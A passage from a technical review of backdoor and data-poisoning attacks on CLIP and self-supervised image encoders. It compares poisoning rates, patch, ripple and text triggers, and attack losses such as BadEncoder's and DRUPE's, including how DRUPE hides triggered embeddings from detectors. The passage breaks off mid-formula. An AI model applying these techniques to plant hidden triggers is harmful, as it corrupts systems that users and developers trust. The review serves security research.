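Carlini and Terzis expected a patch in a fixed corner to be easier to learn than one placed at random. This was true with 75 poisoned images (0.0025% of the data), where the z-score was 2.5 for fixed placement and close to zero for random placement.

Above about 300 images, random placement overtook the fixed patch. Adding more images made random placement much more effective but helped the fixed patch only slightly. A backdoor trained with random placement also worked wherever the patch appeared in the test image, whereas one trained with the patch in a fixed corner weakened when the patch moved. A likely explanation is that a network can learn a fixed patch as a detail of one corner but has to learn a moving patch as a separate object, which takes more examples.

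With 0.0025% of the training data poisoned, a 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect, but a 4 × 4 patch, which covers 16 of the image's about 50,000 pixels, produced a backdoor. The effect grew with patch size up to 16 × 16. Larger patches worked no better, and the effect may have declined at 32 × 32. Carlini and Terzis also varied model and dataset size. A later section covers those results, which matter mostly for large models.

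### From 50% to nearly 100%

Later papers report much higher success at the same or lower poisoning rates. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, describe the attack as almost perfect at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and their own patch backdoor reached 100% success. They say they reproduced Carlini and Terzis's results, but their success rate is twice as high. Bansal and colleagues reached 98.1% with 300 poisoned images and 95.3% with 75.

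All three teams used a ResNet-50 and Conceptual Captions, though Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of the pairs because many links had expired. The three setups differed more in other ways.

| | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Epochs | 30 | 64 | 30 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW | AdamW |
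| Target class | Random ImageNet class | Banana | Banana |
| False captions | From the training data | Such as "a photo of a banana" | From a template |
| Success at about 0.01% | About 50% | 98.1% | 100% |

The gap could come from the optimiser and its settings, the target class or the captions, but none of the three papers tests these separately. Longer training does not explain it, because Bansal and colleagues' 75 images appeared 4,800 times in total over 64 epochs, about half as often as Carlini and Terzis's 300 images over 30 epochs. Batch size does not explain it either, because Huang and colleagues kept both the batch size and the number of epochs.

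The wording of the captions is a strong candidate explanation, because "A photo of a banana" is almost exactly the description that a zero-shot classifier uses. If the false pairs contain that sentence, training brings triggered images closer to the classifier's description whether it moves the image embedding or the text embedding. This largely removes the difficulty that Carlini and Terzis solved with varied captions.

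The target class probably matters too. Huang and colleagues chose "banana" partly because the word is frequent in Conceptual Captions. Many ImageNet classes are rare in web captions, so an attack that succeeds 50% of the time on average across random classes could still succeed almost every time on common ones.

The results for 75 images also cast doubt on the findings about placement. Bansal and colleagues placed their patch at random and still reached 95.3%, at a poisoning rate where Carlini and Terzis had found that random placement had almost no effect. The number of images needed for random placement to work must therefore depend on the rest of the set-up.

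Near-perfect success at 0.01% also applies only to some attacks. Huang and colleagues tested other triggers at 0.1%, after a coarse search for the lowest rate that worked well. On the ResNet-50, success then ranged from 67.3% for a faint periodic pattern to 98.3% for an optimised trigger. (BadCLIP, covered in a later section, also optimises its trigger.) On a vision transformer, a different kind of image encoder, the patch reached 99.8% at 0.1%, but a trigger that slightly warps the image reached only 12.2%.

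True captions can also plant a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues added a patch to 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas, leaving the captions unchanged. The attack succeeded 83.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the same number of false captions. Huang and colleagues reached 95.0% with this approach on the ResNet-50, at a poisoning rate of 0.07%, but only 19.0% on the vision transformer. These weaker results fit the weaker pull that matching pairs exert.

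### Sheep, aeroplanes and image search

Carlini and Terzis focused on the image encoder, though they mention that they could also attack the text encoder. Yang, He and colleagues studied the text side in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) through image search, where a user types a query and the system returns the images whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

The poisoned model was OpenAI's released CLIP, trained for ten more epochs on captioned photographs that included false pairs. In one experiment, the false pairs matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, so that searches for sheep would return aeroplanes. The attack has no special trigger word, so any sentence about sheep should set it off.

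An attack with 125 false pairs, or 0.08% of the data, raised the share of sheep queries with an aeroplane among the first ten results from 20.0% to 93.6%. A similar attack on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, poisoned 0.24% of the data and raised the share of boat queries with a dog among the first ten results from 11.6% to 51.6%.

Yang, He and colleagues tried every combination of 20 classes and found that "person" was the hardest class to target. Many photographs filed under other classes also contain people, so the training data held far more true pairs involving people than were labelled "person". The false pairs therefore made up a smaller share of all the pairs involving people.

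They then froze one encoder at a time, which tests directly whether a model can learn false pairs through either encoder alone. The figures below are averages over five runs of the sheep attack. The last column gives the position of the highest-ranked aeroplane in the search results.

| Encoders that could change | Aeroplane ranked first | Aeroplane in top ten | Average best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
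| Both | 20.8% | 95.8% | 2.4 |
| Image only | 13.0% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
| Text only | 25.1% | 88.3% | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0% | 1.9% | 83.6 |

Changing either encoder alone was enough, which confirms that Carlini and Terzis were right to worry about where the false association would end up. Changing only the text encoder made an aeroplane rank first more often, while changing only the image encoder gave a better average rank.

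When both encoders are trainable, it is less clear which one changes more. The paper's main text identifies the image encoder, based on how far embeddings moved from those of a clean model. In five repeated runs, however, the text embeddings moved slightly further (a cosine distance of 0.103, against 0.094 for images). When the researchers kept only one caption per image, the image embeddings again moved further (0.047, against 0.044 for text). These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish that one encoder is more vulnerable.

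### Captions whose background fits

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) returned to training from scratch and tried to improve the poisoned captions. A caption usually describes a setting as well as an object, so an attacker who borrows the caption also borrows the setting. The caption about the hoop, for example, pulls a photograph partly toward rural homes. If many of the borrowed settings have little to do with the target class, the captions' average direction lies further from that class, and the attack weakens.

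Suitable captions can also be scarce. In a collection of 1 million pairs, Yao and colleagues found fewer than 30 for more than half of ImageNet's classes.

ToxicTextCLIP addresses the two problems separately. A selector removes a few words at a time from each caption to find a remainder that fits the image well but contains little information about the class. It treats this remainder as the background, then favours captions whose background is closest to the target class. For basketball, this would presumably mean a court rather than a farmhouse. A text generator then produces more captions from the selected ones and their images. Both parts use OpenAI's released CLIP, so the attacker does not need access to the victim's model.

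Yao and colleagues tested targeted poisoning on 24 photographs, each with 35 false captions, in models trained on 1 million pairs. On Conceptual Captions, 23 of the 24 photographs (95.83%) received the attacker's label, compared with 15 (62.5%) for the method of Yang, He and colleagues. On YFCC, the counts were 22 and 16, respectively. Accuracy on clean images fell from 33.4% to 32.2% on Conceptual Captions.

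The overall gain is large, but 24 photographs are too few to show how much each part contributes. After removing only the selector or only the generator, the attack still succeeded on 20 or 21 photographs. The paper's text and table contradict each other about which removal reduced the attack's success more.

### A trigger in the query

Yao and colleagues also planted backdoors whose trigger is text. They paired photographs of boats with captions about other things and added either the rare word "zx" or the sentence "Please return high-quality results." to the captions. A search that contains the trigger should return boats, whatever else the query describes. An ordinary user might type the sentence, so the attacker may not always have to supply the trigger at test time.

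The table gives the share of triggered queries for which a boat ranked first (Hit@1). The comparison attack adds the same triggers to randomly chosen captions. In a clean model the share was 0.38%.

| Training data | Trigger | Random captions | ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Word | 72.13% | 92.66% |
| Conceptual Captions | Sentence | 64.41% | 98.68% |
| YFCC | Word | 50.47% | 70.62% |
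| YFCC | Sentence | 67.04% | 79.10% |

The 98.68% in the paper's abstract is the best of these four results. Yao and colleagues attribute the lower figures on YFCC to noisier data, which makes any association, true or false, harder to learn.

These experiments are better evidence than the 24 photographs that the background matters. With the word trigger on Conceptual Captions, generated captions without background selection reached 65.26%, which is worse than random captions. Background selection without generated captions reached 81.32%, and the two together reached 92.66%. The improved captions also raised the Hit@1 of an image backdoor of the kind Carlini and Terzis introduced from 79.27% to 85.73%.

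Researchers disagree about whether text is the easier route in practice. Yao and colleagues argue that text triggers last longer than image triggers, because websites compress and crop pictures but usually copy text unchanged. Huang and colleagues consider images the more practical target. Curators of a web dataset typically keep only a list of links to the pictures, so an attacker who gains control of a linked address can replace the picture after the list is published.

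## How can a trigger be learned from images without labels?

A data-poisoning attacker can choose what the images contain but not how SimCLR pairs them. The simplest attack is to paste a trigger only onto images of the target class. If that class is Rottweilers, for example, the trigger appears only alongside Rottweilers during training, and the encoder learns it as another feature of a Rottweiler.

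### A patch on half the Rottweilers

Saha and colleagues tested this attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. They made each trigger by enlarging a random 4 × 4 grid of coloured pixels to 50 × 50, which covers about 5% of a standard 224 × 224 image. They pasted the trigger at random positions on half the target class's images, about 650, and repeated the experiment with ten random pairings of class and trigger.

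They explain the attack by the kind of shortcut described earlier. A dog can look different from one crop to the next, but the patch is rigid and hardly changes, so detecting it is an easy way to match two views. Since the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder also places it near Rottweilers, and at test time the patch can outweigh the rest of the image.

To measure the effect, they fitted a linear probe with 1% of the labels and counted its false positives for the target class on triggered validation images. With 50 validation images per class, the maximum count is 4,950. The table gives averages over the ten pairings.

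| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 | 2% |

MoCo v2 uses the InfoNCE loss and takes its negatives from a store of recent embeddings. MSF resembles BYOL but also pulls a view toward the nearest neighbours of its partner. None of the three methods lost accuracy on clean images.

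The counts behind these averages varied widely. With MoCo v2, they ranged from 96 for pickup trucks to 1,480 for tabby cats, and with BYOL from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks. The average also rose with the amount of poison. When Saha and colleagues put the patch on every image of the target class, or 1% of the data, the MoCo v2 average rose to 1,683. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, it was close to the level of a clean encoder. A similar number of false captions was enough for Bansal and colleagues to backdoor CLIP, though they used a different dataset and measure.

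The patch has to appear with one class only. Saha and colleagues also pasted it onto 6,500 images chosen at random from all classes, ten times as many as in the main attack. Accuracy on triggered images fell only from 46.6% to 41.7%. They believe this was because the encoder had no particular class to associate with the patch.

The attack was less precise on the full ImageNet. With the patch on all the Rottweilers, the number of triggered images wrongly labelled "Rottweiler" rose from 52 to 1,013. But the five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds, including Dobermans and schipperkes. The patch apparently moved images into the part of the embedding space that holds dogs, and the classifier then divided them among the breeds.

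### Methods that do not compare views

Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled tiles of an image back in order, and RotNet trains one to tell how far an image has been rotated. Neither method trains the network to produce similar representations for two views of an image, and the attack barely affected either method. Saha and colleagues take this as a sign that training for similarity between views creates the weakness.

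The comparison is flawed because Jigsaw and RotNet also produced poor encoders. Their probes were right about 20% of the time on clean images, compared with 50 to 60% for the three vulnerable methods. An encoder that barely recognises Rottweilers can learn little association between them and the patch.

The masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, is a better test because its accuracy was 64%. It also had few false positives. But it did badly with a linear probe on so few labels, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the labelled images instead. They caution that either the training method or the fine-tuning could explain the low number of false positives.

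### Does the trigger have to be in both views?

Another possible explanation for the attack is that random cropping sometimes leaves the patch in one view and the dog in the other. Matching those two views would link the patch to the dog directly, without the encoder needing to detect the patch in both.

Saha and colleagues tested whether the attack works because the trigger appears in only one of an image's two views. For each poisoned image, they gave one randomly chosen side of MoCo v2 a view of the patched photograph and the other side a view of the same photograph without the patch. The average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. If this split drove the attack, it should have worked at least as well as before.

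Saha and colleagues tested whether the encoder had simply not learned to detect a patch that it never saw in both views. They added patched images from random classes, equal to another 0.5% of the data, with the patch in both views. These images could teach the encoder what the patch looks like without linking it to any class. The count was 47, so learning the patch from other images did not restore the attack's success. They conclude that the attack probably does not rely on pairs with the trigger in only one view.

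The one-view test doesn't rule out split views in general, because both of its views came from a photograph of the dog. The encoder could match them by the dog, and ignoring the patch lowered the loss because the patch only made the views differ. Ignoring the trigger no longer helps if one view contains the trigger without the dog and the other contains the dog without the trigger. Later attacks arrange composite images to produce such pairs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, still mention split views when they explain how attacks like Saha's work, but they don't discuss the one-view test.

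### A ripple across the whole image

If the trigger must appear in both views, a small patch wastes many of the poisoned images, because cropping often removes the patch from at least one view. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by moving the patch from random positions to the lower-right corner, where crops tend to miss it. The attack's success rate against SimCLR fell from 33.2% to 10.5%, about chance for ten classes. A patch in a fixed corner could still work against CLIP, which pairs each image with a caption, so the patch has to survive in only one view.

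Their own attack, CTRL, spreads the trigger over the whole image. It separates the image's colour from its brightness and uses a discrete cosine transform to express the colour as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then strengthens a few of these waves by a fixed amount and converts them back into an image. This leaves a faint, regular ripple of colour, which people rarely notice because human eyes see fine colour detail poorly. As in the patch attack, only images of the target class carry the trigger.

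Any crop of the image contains part of the ripple. Flipping the crop leaves the ripple in place, and enlarging it stretches the ripple but preserves the pattern. Converting the crop to grey removes the ripple, but Li and colleagues did this to only 20% of views, so both views keep their colour 64% of the time. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) had similarly argued that a frequency trigger lets a model learn the trigger and object together because it overlaps the whole image.

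With 1% of the data poisoned, CTRL succeeded against SimCLR 85.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet-100, with images shrunk to 64 × 64, it succeeded only 20.4% of the time. The paper's headline figure of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 depends on a stronger trigger at test time. The attacker can keep the ripple faint in the training data and then amplify it at test time. In one experiment, amplifying it fivefold raised the success rate from 36% to 99%.

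Fine-tuning alone may not explain why the masked autoencoder resisted the patch. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a whole SimCLR network instead of only its classifier, CTRL's success rate was still 71.7%, down from 86.3%. With a weaker trigger, it fell from 67.3% to 65.1%. However, their attack and network were different from those in the autoencoder experiment.

### What blurring does

Li and colleagues left Gaussian blur out of their training, although both SimCLR's original recipe and MoCo v2 include it. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which preserves gradual changes in colour but cancels out the peaks and troughs of closely spaced ripples.

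When Sun and colleagues added blur to SimSiam training on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%. In their Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues found that blur also lowered CTRL's success rate against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, from 81.1% to 22.0%.

*Checkerboard* (2026), which studies a trigger that alternates from one pixel to the next, found that the attack's success rate on ImageNet-100 was still 80.3% under weak blur but fell to between 9.7% and 12.5% under stronger blur. A coarser checkerboard combined with more poisoned data recovered much of the loss. Blur therefore works mainly against fine patterns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers face a trade-off, since lower frequencies make CTRL more effective but easier to see.

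Sun and colleagues tried to design a trigger that would survive the victim's whole training. They used a generator, a network that adds a faint pattern suited to each image, and trained it against a simulated victim. One loop runs contrastive training on the poisoned data, and the other adjusts the generator so that triggered images stay close to the target class. With blur, this attack reached a 99.1% success rate on ImageNet-100. As mentioned earlier, however, its images often pass for the target class even with a clean encoder. After adjusting for that, Chen and colleagues put its success on ImageNet-100 at 23 to 47%, depending on the training method.

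### How strong should the trigger be?

Li and colleagues offer a simple model of why the ripple ends up near the target class. Let x be an image of the target class, r the trigger and f the encoder. They assume that the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture of the two:

f(x ⊕ r) = (1 − w) f(x) + w f(r)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, stands for the strength of the trigger. Writing x⁺ and r⁺ for the second view, the similarity between two views of the triggered image is

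(1 − w)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + w² f(r)·f(r⁺) + w(1 − w) ( f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺) )

The first term compares the object with itself and the second compares the trigger with itself. The last term compares object and trigger. Training raises the whole sum to nearly 1, say to at least 1 − ε for some small ε. The object–object and trigger–trigger similarities cannot exceed 1, so the cross-comparisons have to supply the rest. Rearranging gives

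f(x)·f(r) ≥ 1 − ε / (2w(1 − w))

So matching two triggered views also forces the trigger's embedding toward that of the object.

The last step is to put the trigger on an image from another class. If the encoder spreads its embeddings evenly, an unrelated image is on average at right angles to the target class and contributes nothing to the similarity. The expected similarity between the triggered image and a target-class image is then at least

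w − ε / (2(1 − w))

With ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.09 at w = 0.1, 0.48 at w = 0.5 and 0.80 at w = 0.9, but about −0.01 at w = 0.99. A weak trigger hardly moves the image. When the trigger is very strong, the cross-comparisons have almost no weight, and the encoder can achieve a low loss by matching triggers to each other without relating them to the dog.

Li and colleagues conclude that entanglement first rises with trigger strength and then falls. Their theorem shows this only for the guaranteed minimum similarity, so the actual similarity could stay high where the guarantee fails. The model also only approximates how real encoders mix features. The evidence for the decline therefore comes mainly from experiments.

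To measure entanglement, Li and colleagues took triggered images from all classes of CIFAR-10 and found the 100 nearest clean images to each in embedding space. The entanglement ratio is the share of these neighbours that belong to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate followed the same pattern but started to fall later. Li and colleagues suggest that the classifier keeps assigning the target class until the triggered images have moved far enough away from that class. A supervised backdoor with the same kind of trigger rose to about 100% and stayed there.

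### Learning the trigger and the object together

Several of the same researchers examined this difference in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They trained supervised and contrastive models on poisoned images of the target class and compared where those images ended up in feature space. Their version of the entanglement ratio works in the opposite direction, starting from clean images of the target class and counting how many of their nearest neighbours are poisoned.

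For MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio was about 31%, roughly the same as the share of neighbours that were clean images of the target class. The encoder barely separated these clean images from the poisoned ones. In the supervised models, poisoned images were no closer to the target class than images of other classes were, even though the classifier gave poisoned and target-class images the same label. A supervised loss only requires the right label, so the network can keep triggered images in a separate cluster. Contrastive training has no labels to connect the two groups, so the attack works only if their embeddings overlap.

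The supervised loss dropped much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, in some cases reaching zero within a few epochs. The contrastive loss fell at a similar pace on both, presumably because matching two views of a poisoned image still involves learning about the object.

To see how much of the object survives in the embedding, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the embeddings of clean images and those of their triggered copies, which is how much can be learned about one embedding from the other. For the supervised model, strengthening the ripple quickly raised attack success to about 100%, where it stayed while the mutual information dropped to its minimum. The network could therefore discard the object and still carry out the attack. In the contrastive models, the mutual information fell gradually. Attack success peaked while some mutual information remained,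 then fell once the trigger had crowded out the object.

The estimates come from 2,000 points in a high-dimensional space, so their exact values are not very reliable. But a simpler experiment with patches on CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern in the attack success rate, where chance is about 10%.

| Patch size (image is 32 × 32) | Share of image | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.1% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
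| 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 22% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 × 20 | 39% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The best size depends on the training method, which an attacker who only supplies data may not know. The rates near zero are lower than chance, so the triggered images must have gathered somewhere that the classifier assigned to another class, rather than keeping their correct labels or scattering at random.

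Features for the trigger and the object also developed together across the network's layers. A classifier attached to an early layer of a poisoned SimCLR encoder had a clean accuracy of 64.5% and an attack success rate of 15.2%, while one attached to the last layer had 83.1% and 86.4%. Defenders therefore have little chance of finding the poison by looking for a separate cluster or a fast-falling loss, as the section on defences explains.

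### Why reports of the same attack disagree

Later papers that re-tested Saha and colleagues' patch attack reported success rates from about 5% to 70%. The table gives the original false-positive counts as percentages for comparison.

| Tested by | Dataset | Poisoned images | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 650 | – | 29% | – | 9% |
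| Li and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 1,300 | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 1,300 | 6.2% | 13.9% | 13.1% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | 650 | 33.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 50.9% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 20.8% | 17.0% | 12.9% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 69.2% | 40.1% | 69.1% | 67.6% |

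Patch size probably accounts for some of the gap. Chen and colleagues used the original 50 × 50 patch on ImageNet-100. Li and colleagues give 5 × 5 as their example, which would cover 0.6% of a 64 × 64 image. On CIFAR-10 the patches were 8 × 8 and 5 × 5, so the larger covered about 2.5 times the area of the smaller.

The papers also use different amounts of poison. Chen and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, but they poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, which is 5%, five times the rate in the other two papers. The higher rate cannot explain the ImageNet-100 results, where Chen and colleagues used half as much poison and still had much more success.

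The attack's success also depends on the probe, the classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings, and on how many labels it is trained with. When Saha and colleagues fitted their probe with 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the average number of false positives rose from 461 to 606 for MoCo v2 and from 1,442 to 1,872 for BYOL. A better probe assigns images to the target class more reliably, including triggered images that lie near it. Chen and colleagues trained their encoders for 300 epochs instead of 200 and rescaled the embeddings before fitting the probe. Their MoCo v2 probe reached 67.9% clean accuracy, compared with 49.9% for Saha and colleagues' probe with 1% of the labels.

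Results also depend on the choice of target. The original MoCo v2 counts varied fifteenfold across ten pairings, so testing one class could give a result almost anywhere in that range. Li and colleagues cite the attack's original success rate on ImageNet-100 as 2% or less, which fits only the weakest pairings.

Sun and colleagues attribute similar disagreements about CTRL to the quality of the victim's training. In their tests against SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CTRL succeeded 32.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% in the original paper. Their encoder had a clean accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% in the original, and they argue that a real victim would prefer the more accurate encoder. Accuracy may explain the CTRL results, but it does not explain the patch results. On ImageNet-100, the SimCLR encoders of Sun and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues both had an accuracy of about 71%,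 but the patch succeeded 6.2% of the time against one and 33.9% against the other.

The papers changed several of these factors at once, so a comparison within one set-up is more reliable. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary supervised classifiers on the same patched images. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 24.8% of the time, less often than against any of the four contrastive methods. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 80.9% of the time, more often than against any of them. Neither supervised nor contrastive training was consistently safer when the attacker could only mark images of the target class.

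## What do attackers who control training change in the loss?

A data-poisoning attacker depends on the victim's contrastive loss to connect the trigger to the target class. An attacker who controls training can replace that loss with one that makes the connection directly. BadEncoder, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021, applies such a loss to an already trained encoder and needs neither labels nor captions. Its successors try to make the backdoor harder to detect or remove.

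### BadEncoder's three terms

Let f be the clean encoder, which stays frozen, and f′ a copy whose weights the attacker alters. The attacker also has a set of unlabelled images x, a trigger t and a reference image r of the target class. With one trigger and one reference image, the attacker minimises

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where s is cosine similarity and

- L₀ = −average over x of s( f′(x ⊕ t), f′(r) )
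- L₁ = −s( f′(r), f(r) )
- L₂ = −average over x of s( f′(x), f(x) )

L₀ pulls every triggered image toward the reference image. L₁ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, and L₂ does the same for ordinary images, which preserves clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues set both λ weights to 1, so the lowest possible loss is −3.

Suppose the reference image is a truck. A customer's classifier learns which part of the embedding space holds trucks. If the reference image falls there, the triggered images do too, and the classifier labels them as trucks. The attack therefore depends on the classifier labeling the reference image correctly.

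L₀ has no negatives and no temperature. Unlike InfoNCE, it has a constant gradient with respect to similarity, as BYOL's loss does. The attack also bypasses the projection head and acts directly on the encoder's outputs, which classifiers use.

A loss without negatives risks collapse. If the attacker used only L₀ and L₁, an encoder that gave every image the vector f(r) would minimise both terms and be useless. L₂ prevents this by training f′ to reproduce the clean encoder's vectors, which differ between images because the clean encoder was trained with negatives.

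Jia and colleagues removed each loss term in turn, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier trained on STL10. With the clean encoder, the classifier's accuracy was 76.14%.

| Term removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| L₀ (triggered images match the reference) | 9.48% | 76.48% |
| L₁ (reference image stays put) | 59.15% | 75.85% |
| L₂ (ordinary images stay put) | 9.09% | 50.08% |

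Without L₀ there is no backdoor, and the attack success rate is close to the baseline of 10.38%. Without L₁, the triggered images and the reference image can end up together anywhere in the embedding space, including outside the target class. CLIP attackers face the same difficulty when a false pair moves the caption instead of the image. Without L₂, clean accuracy drops by 26 points, which suggests a partial collapse. The attack also fails in that case, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the poor classifier mislabeling the reference image itself.

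Weighting L₂ too heavily also weakens the backdoor. The attack's success rate began to fall once λ₂ exceeded about 1, but stayed stable with λ₁ as high as 10.

### From small encoders to CLIP

For their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 or STL10, then ran the attack for 200 epochs on 50,000 unlabelled images. The trigger was a white 10 × 10 square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image, and they took one reference image for each target class from the internet. Across six combinations of encoder and downstream dataset, the attack succeeded 95.0% to 99.7% of the time.

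Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in most cases. The exception was SVHN, where it rose by 8.5 to 10.8 points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved the encoder's features for SVHN's cluttered pictures of house numbers.

The unlabelled images can differ in kind from the encoder's training data. Replacing 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 photographs of food lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.6% to 98.2% on STL10, but from 98.3% to 84.8% on SVHN. One encoder can also hold several backdoors. With a separate trigger for each of three downstream datasets, the success rates were 93.4%, 100% and 100%.

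They then attacked two released encoders, Google's SimCLR and OpenAI's CLIP. For SimCLR, they used 1% of ImageNet's training images as the unlabelled set. For CLIP, they altered only the image encoder, and they used CIFAR-10 because OpenAI had not published CLIP's training data. The table gives attack success rates. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes.

| Encoder and classifier | GTSRB | STL10 | SVHN |
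|---|---|---|---|
| Google's encoder, trained classifier | 98.93% | 99.99% | 99.93% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | 99.33% | 99.81% | 99.99% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 99.82% | 99.96% | 100.00% |

L₂ is especially important for zero-shot classification. A trained classifier can adapt if the image embeddings shift, but the text encoder has not changed, so the class descriptions keep their old embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy on STL10 fell slightly, from 94.6% to 92.8%.

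The 100% attack success rate on SVHN overstates the backdoor's effect, because clean CLIP classified only 11.7% of these digits correctly and already assigned 53.6% of the triggered ones to the target class.

### Where the triggered images end up

*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang et al., 2024) showed that BadEncoder leaves conspicuous traces in the embedding space. Two triggered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for two clean images. This follows from L₀, which pulls the embedding of every triggered image toward that of the reference image. If each triggered image has a cosine similarity of at least c with the reference image, any two have a cosine similarity of at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.96 for c = 0.99.

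The embeddings of triggered images also lay far from those of clean images. Tao and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set must move to match the other. It was 0.1073, about 14 times the distance between two random sets of clean embeddings.

Part of the gap may arise because BadEncoder's loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector, so the loss does not constrain the length of embeddings. Tao and colleagues found that a few coordinates of the triggered embeddings were unusually large. Forcing the lengths to match those of clean embeddings roughly halved the distance, but the triggered images remained outliers.

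Their own attack, DRUPE, keeps the idea of holding clean images and reference images in place. It changes how the triggered images move:

- **Distance to clean images.** DRUPE reduces the Wasserstein distance between the two clouds, divided by the spread of the clean one. Without the division, training could reduce the distance by shrinking the whole embedding space. To make the calculation manageable, DRUPE projects the embeddings onto random lines and combines the distances along them.
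- **Nearest reference.** Each triggered image moves toward whichever reference image is closest. The attacker usually starts with three references and makes 50 variants of each by cropping and recolouring, to imitate the variety of a real class.
- **Repulsion.** Triggered images push one another apart, as do variants of different reference images.

The repulsion works somewhat like the negatives that BadEncoder dropped, but only within these two groups. It spreads the triggered images out, while the pull toward the nearest reference keeps them near the target class.

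The table gives averages over nine combinations of encoder and downstream dataset. The relative distance is the Wasserstein distance divided by the standard deviation of the clean embeddings.

| | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.01% | 97.65% |
| Clean accuracy | 81.31% | 80.52% |
| Similarity of two triggered images | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Similarity of two clean images | 0.33 | 0.31 |
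| Relative distance | 12.27 | 0.77 |

DRUPE thus hides the triggered images among the clean ones while lowering attack success by little more than one point. This lets it evade two detectors that catch BadEncoder (see the section on defences).

DRUPE is weaker in some other settings. Tao and colleagues attacked zero-shot CLIP by matching triggered images to the embedding of the target description, and DRUPE succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder. DRUPE's success rate was 84.0% on a vision transformer trained with a newer method than SimCLR, and 68.2% when all three reference images were atypical of their class. It fell from 96.7% to 48.6% when the victim retrained the whole network on the downstream data instead of only the classifier, so a backdoor that is hard to see in the embedding space can still be easy to overwrite.

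BadEncoder and DRUPE both used a visible square as the trigger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, found that invisible triggers designed for supervised learning work less well on self-supervised encoders. They attribute this to an overlap between triggered images and the altered views used in training. A trigger that slightly changes an image's colour, for example, resembles the colour distortion that SimCLR teaches an encoder to ignore. Their attack optimises a faint trigger to differ from these alterations.

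### BadCLIP fits the trigger to the model

BadEncoder adjusts the encoder to fit a fixed trigger. In *BadCLIP* (2024), Liang, Zhu and colleagues first adapt the trigger to the encoder, then train with the ordinary CLIP loss, including its negatives. They reason that a backdoor is harder to detect if the weights need little change to respond to the trigger. It should also be harder to remove if triggered images already resemble real images of the target class, because later training on real images has little to correct.

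The target class was "banana". With CLIP's weights frozen, the attacker adjusts the pixels of a 16 × 16 patch to minimise

L_trigger = L_text + λ₁ · max( 0, d₊ − λ₂d₋ + m )

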